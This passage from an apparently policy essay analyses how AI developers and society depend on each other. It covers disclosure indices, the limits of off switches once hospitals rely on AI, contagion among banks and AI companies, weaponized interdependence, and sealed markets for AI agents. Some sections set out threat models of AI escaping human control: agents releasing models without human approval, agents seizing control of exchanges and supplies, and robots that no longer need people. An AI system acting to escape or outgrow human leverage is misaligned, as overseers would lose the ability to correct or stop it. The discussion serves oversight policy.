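The breakdown by supplier is essential because totals can hide a change in who depends on whom, as they did for the Dutch banks. Developers should report some events sooner than the quarterly report. For example, they could be required to disclose within days the first time they let agents release a model without human approval.

Developers will object that rivals could learn from this information, and some of it would have to stay confidential. Anthropic's agreement with METR offers a partial model. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An index could similarly publish ranges and mark the ones that rest on confidential data.

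Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to its own risk teams', and have them monitor metrics such as the share of research that AI leads. This would help measure one developer, for as long as it consented. A full index would need a law requiring developers to report. The law would also have to cover their suppliers, because a developer that buys research from 40 firms may not know how much of that work the firms' employees still do.

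## When does more interdependence add to the danger?

A developer's need for people restrains it only if people can tolerate the consequences of withholding what it needs. That gets harder as hospitals, banks and governments rely more on AI. Some kinds of interdependence also create dangers of their own. A rising score on an index of interdependence could therefore mean that the danger is growing.

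### When switching AI off costs too much

Suppose a health regulator can legally order hospitals to stop using an AI system that reads scans and schedules operations. The regulator suspects a fault and expects €200 million of harm a month if the system stays on. If the hospitals still have staff who can do the work by hand, a month without the system costs €50 million, and the regulator will order it off. If those staff have left, a month without it costs €1 billion, and the regulator will probably let it run, even though the law and the fault are the same.

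*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why an off switch may not be enough. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. People also have to notice the danger, work out which components are causing it, and isolate them while essential services continue. An off switch only helps them isolate a component they have already found.

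The paper's remedies are independent fallback systems, people who keep the expertise to work without the AI, and tested procedures for switching over. Independence matters most, because a second copy of the same model in another data centre keeps a hospital running after a fire in the first, but doesn't help if the model itself is faulty, and adds another copy to switch off.

Even replacing one AI system with another can be slow. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon allowed about seven months to replace Claude with other AI systems. Doing without AI altogether would have been much harder.

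The objection is serious, but it concerns society's dependence on AI, not developers' dependence on people. A hospital that can work without AI makes it easier to switch a system off, and the developer still needs people as much as before. But keeping that ability requires spare staff and practice days, which cost money every year, and a hospital that cuts them looks more efficient until it needs them. Most hospitals will probably keep too little of both unless regulators require more.

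### How failures spread

Two services can fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call common-mode failure, or because one brings down the other, which is propagation. A run of outages in November 2026 seems to have involved both. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, all had problems within about a week.

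When Microsoft's servers failed, the failure propagated to businesses around the world, which lost email and other tools. The Trump administration saw no sign that the latest outages were linked. But they may have had a common background, because *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams were rushing to fix security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some of the fixes caused system failures.

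A single company can rarely see such risks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when many financial firms build services on the same few AI models, each firm's choice may be reasonable, but together they create a weakness that none of them can see or fix alone. Regulators can see more, and the European Union's digital resilience rules for finance, known as DORA, already cover technology suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expected Britain to bring major AI providers under similar rules by the end of 2026.

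#### Evidence from European banks

Financial ties can spread losses in the same way. In the European Central Bank working paper *Interconnectedness of the banking sector as a vulnerability to crises*, Peltonen, Rancan and Sarlin (2015) examined whether better-connected banks were in more danger. They covered 14 European countries from 2000 to early 2012 and divided each economy into seven sectors, such as banks, households and government. For every quarter, they mapped the loans, deposits, securities and shares that connected these 98 sectors and measured how central each country's banks were in the network.

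They then found that adding centrality to 14 standard indicators, such as house prices and the flow of credit, helped to identify the 24 months before a banking crisis. A quarter from this period received a higher risk score than a quarter outside it 73% of the time with the standard indicators alone, and 80% of the time with centrality added.

Peltonen and colleagues also scored each model by how much it reduced errors compared with the best guess someone could make without a model. They counted a missed pre-crisis quarter as four times as bad as a false alarm. Adding centrality raised the score from 23% to 49%.

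Most of that gain vanished in a test closer to real forecasting, in which the model for each quarter used only data available by then:

| | Pre-crisis quarters identified, out of 96 | False alarms in 366 other quarters | Cost, counting each miss as four false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every quarter | 96 | 366 | 366 |
| Standard indicators | 76 | 102 | 182 |
| Standard indicators and centrality | 71 | 80 | 180 |

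Adding centrality to the model reduced false alarms by 22 but caused it to miss five more pre-crisis quarters, so its score rose only from 50% to 51%. More than half of its alarms were still false.

All the crises in the data began in 2007 or 2008, so the data cover a single wave that hit 11 countries. Anything that rose across Europe in the years before would look like a warning sign. Peltonen and colleagues also had to estimate the ties within each country from sectors' totals, with the same kind of method that would have hidden the warning in the Dutch interbank data. Their results suggest that banking sectors with more central positions in the network were more exposed in 2008, but they are weak evidence that centrality would predict the next crisis.

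They found a clear link with crises only when centrality was medium or high. The effect of ties might change like this because spreading a loss among more creditors can prevent failures when the loss is small but cause more of them when it is large. Suppose a company fails and its creditors, who have reserves of $5 billion each, lose $12 billion between them. A single creditor would fail too, but four creditors would lose $3 billion each and survive. If the loss were $40 billion, a single creditor would still fail, but four creditors would lose $10 billion each and all fail.

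#### AI companies that finance one another

AI companies owe and invest large sums, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt many of them at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps the industry's ties using over 13,000 public documents. In one loop in its data, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI's sales collapsed, Microsoft could lose a customer and see the value of its OpenAI shares fall at the same time.

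The map also shows that a few companies, chiefly Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, connect otherwise separate groups, so trouble at one of them could reach several groups. The most connected tenth of companies have about 80% of the ties. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, though one of their three measures indicates the opposite. They count reported relationships rather than money, so the map cannot show how far a loss would spread.

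Contagion would also weaken outsiders' leverage. In 2008 governments rescued banks because they feared what a collapse would do to everyone else. A government with the same fear about a large AI developer could not credibly threaten to let it fail.

These are good reasons not to use density as a measure of safety, but they don't mean that developers should need people less. An index that treats AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers as one group would leave out their ties to each other. Regulators could require larger reserves, or limit how much one AI company may owe another, without reducing the industry's need for workers, customers or permission.

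### Exploiting dependence

A stronger party may encourage a weaker one to depend on it so that it can exploit that dependence later. In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought crops from south-eastern Europe at above world prices, so those countries would have earned less by selling elsewhere. An AI developer could similarly charge less than its costs until customers had laid off the people who used to do the work, then raise its prices or ask for political favours.

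Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that dependence can arise without anyone planning it. Companies build networks to save money, and newcomers tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

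Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a hub. The first is surveillance, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The second is limiting or punishing others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that runs a messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after pressure from the United States, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned.

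A government needs both authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

AI developers could serve both purposes, because requests may reveal a customer's software, plans and legal problems, and a developer can end access at once. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how a cut-off could work. Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice, according to *Programmable Sovereignty*, and foreign customers then lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

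Most countries have little computing power of their own to use if they lose access to foreign AI. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China about 15%, and all other countries 10%, though it says the figure for China is probably too low. AI developers' need for government permission has restrained them more clearly than any other form of dependence, but it also gives the US government power over people abroad who rely on those developers.

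How long such power lasts depends on the alternatives. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while American models are clearly better and allies trust the terms. If the restrictions are too broad or unpredictable, allies may build their own systems or move closer to China. Keohane and Nye expected unequal dependence to shrink as new hubs developed, whereas Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that hubs reinforce themselves. Farrell and Newman's later Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes a world in which other powers have chokepoints to use against the United States.

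Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how hard it is to leave a hub. A bank gains little from leaving SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too. A company can change its AI model without waiting for anyone else, so a developer should have less power over its customers than SWIFT has over banks. Chip manufacturing is much harder to replace, and even the United States depends on a foreign company for it. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by who supplies whom, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC came first and US federal agencies were near the bottom.

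Dependent countries can also prepare together. An article in Just Security recommends agreements modelled on the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries created after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. For AI, a reserve might be a model that a hospital keeps on its own computers. This model might be less capable than the usual one, but it would keep working if the usual supplier withdrew.

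### Keeping agents' markets apart

In markets where AI agents trade with one another, some separation from people may itself be the safeguard. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, calls a set of such markets a sandbox economy. Its permeability is how much it and the outside world can affect each other.

They expect a highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident and want people to design a less permeable one. They cite 6 May 2010 as a warning, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Researchers generally think automated trading was partly responsible. Agents that also booked hotels, hired robots and bought electricity could spread a similar crash to the rest of the economy before people could react.

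One of their proposals is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose a fault leads agents to try to convert $2 billion worth of their currency into dollars. If the exchange converts at most $10 million an hour, the conversion takes 200 hours, so people have more than eight days to notice and stop it. The limit would not protect people who had bought the agents' currency if its value collapsed.

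Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to do anything of value. They also point out that no single party controls how permeable the market is. A company that restricted its agents might lose business to rivals that didn't restrict theirs, so companies would have to agree on limits or a government would have to impose them.

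This seems to conflict with Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade with people would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. A sealed market would remove that reason. A slow exchange would weaken it much less, because trade can still be valuable when it takes a day instead of a millisecond. But the tighter the limits, the less AI systems would lose by ending the relationship.

Agents in a partly sealed market would still need people to supply their power and repair their computers, and people could close the exchange. But the market might look like decoupling in economic statistics, since the agents would trade mostly with one another. In the closed economy that Drago and Laine fear, companies would no longer need most people. A partly sealed market could become that kind of economy if agents gained control of the exchange and of their own supplies, so an index should record who controls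 both.

### Who needs whom

Two questions separate these cases: whether AI still needs people, and whether people could manage without AI.

| | People could manage without AI | People could not manage without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI still needs people** | Agents trade in a partly sealed market on rented computers, and no essential service relies on them | Agents run a country's hospitals, but engineers have to repair the data centres |
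| **AI no longer needs people** | Robots run an isolated complex of mines, chip factories and data centres, while nearby towns live as before | Robots maintain the data centres, and no hospital has staff who can work without AI |

People are safest in the top left, where they can stop the agents with little harm to themselves. In the top right, the engineers have leverage, but using it would harm patients. In the bottom left, nobody relies on the complex, but people can't restrain it by withholding work, and it might still compete with the towns for land and energy. The bottom right is the most dangerous, because people would have nothing to withhold and could not cope if the complex stopped serving them.

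An index that averaged dependence in the two directions could give the best and worst cases the same score, because each combines high dependence in one direction with low dependence in the other. Publishing the two figures separately distinguishes the two cases.

The remedies for the two kinds of dependence also differ. Fallback systems and trained staff can move a country from the right-hand column to the left. Moving from the bottom row to the top would be much harder, because people would have to make themselves necessary again to systems that could already run without them.

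The removal test can also measure how much people need AI. A hospital could switch its AI off for a planned day and count how many operations it still completes. Rehearsing this would also make the hospital better able to work without AI.
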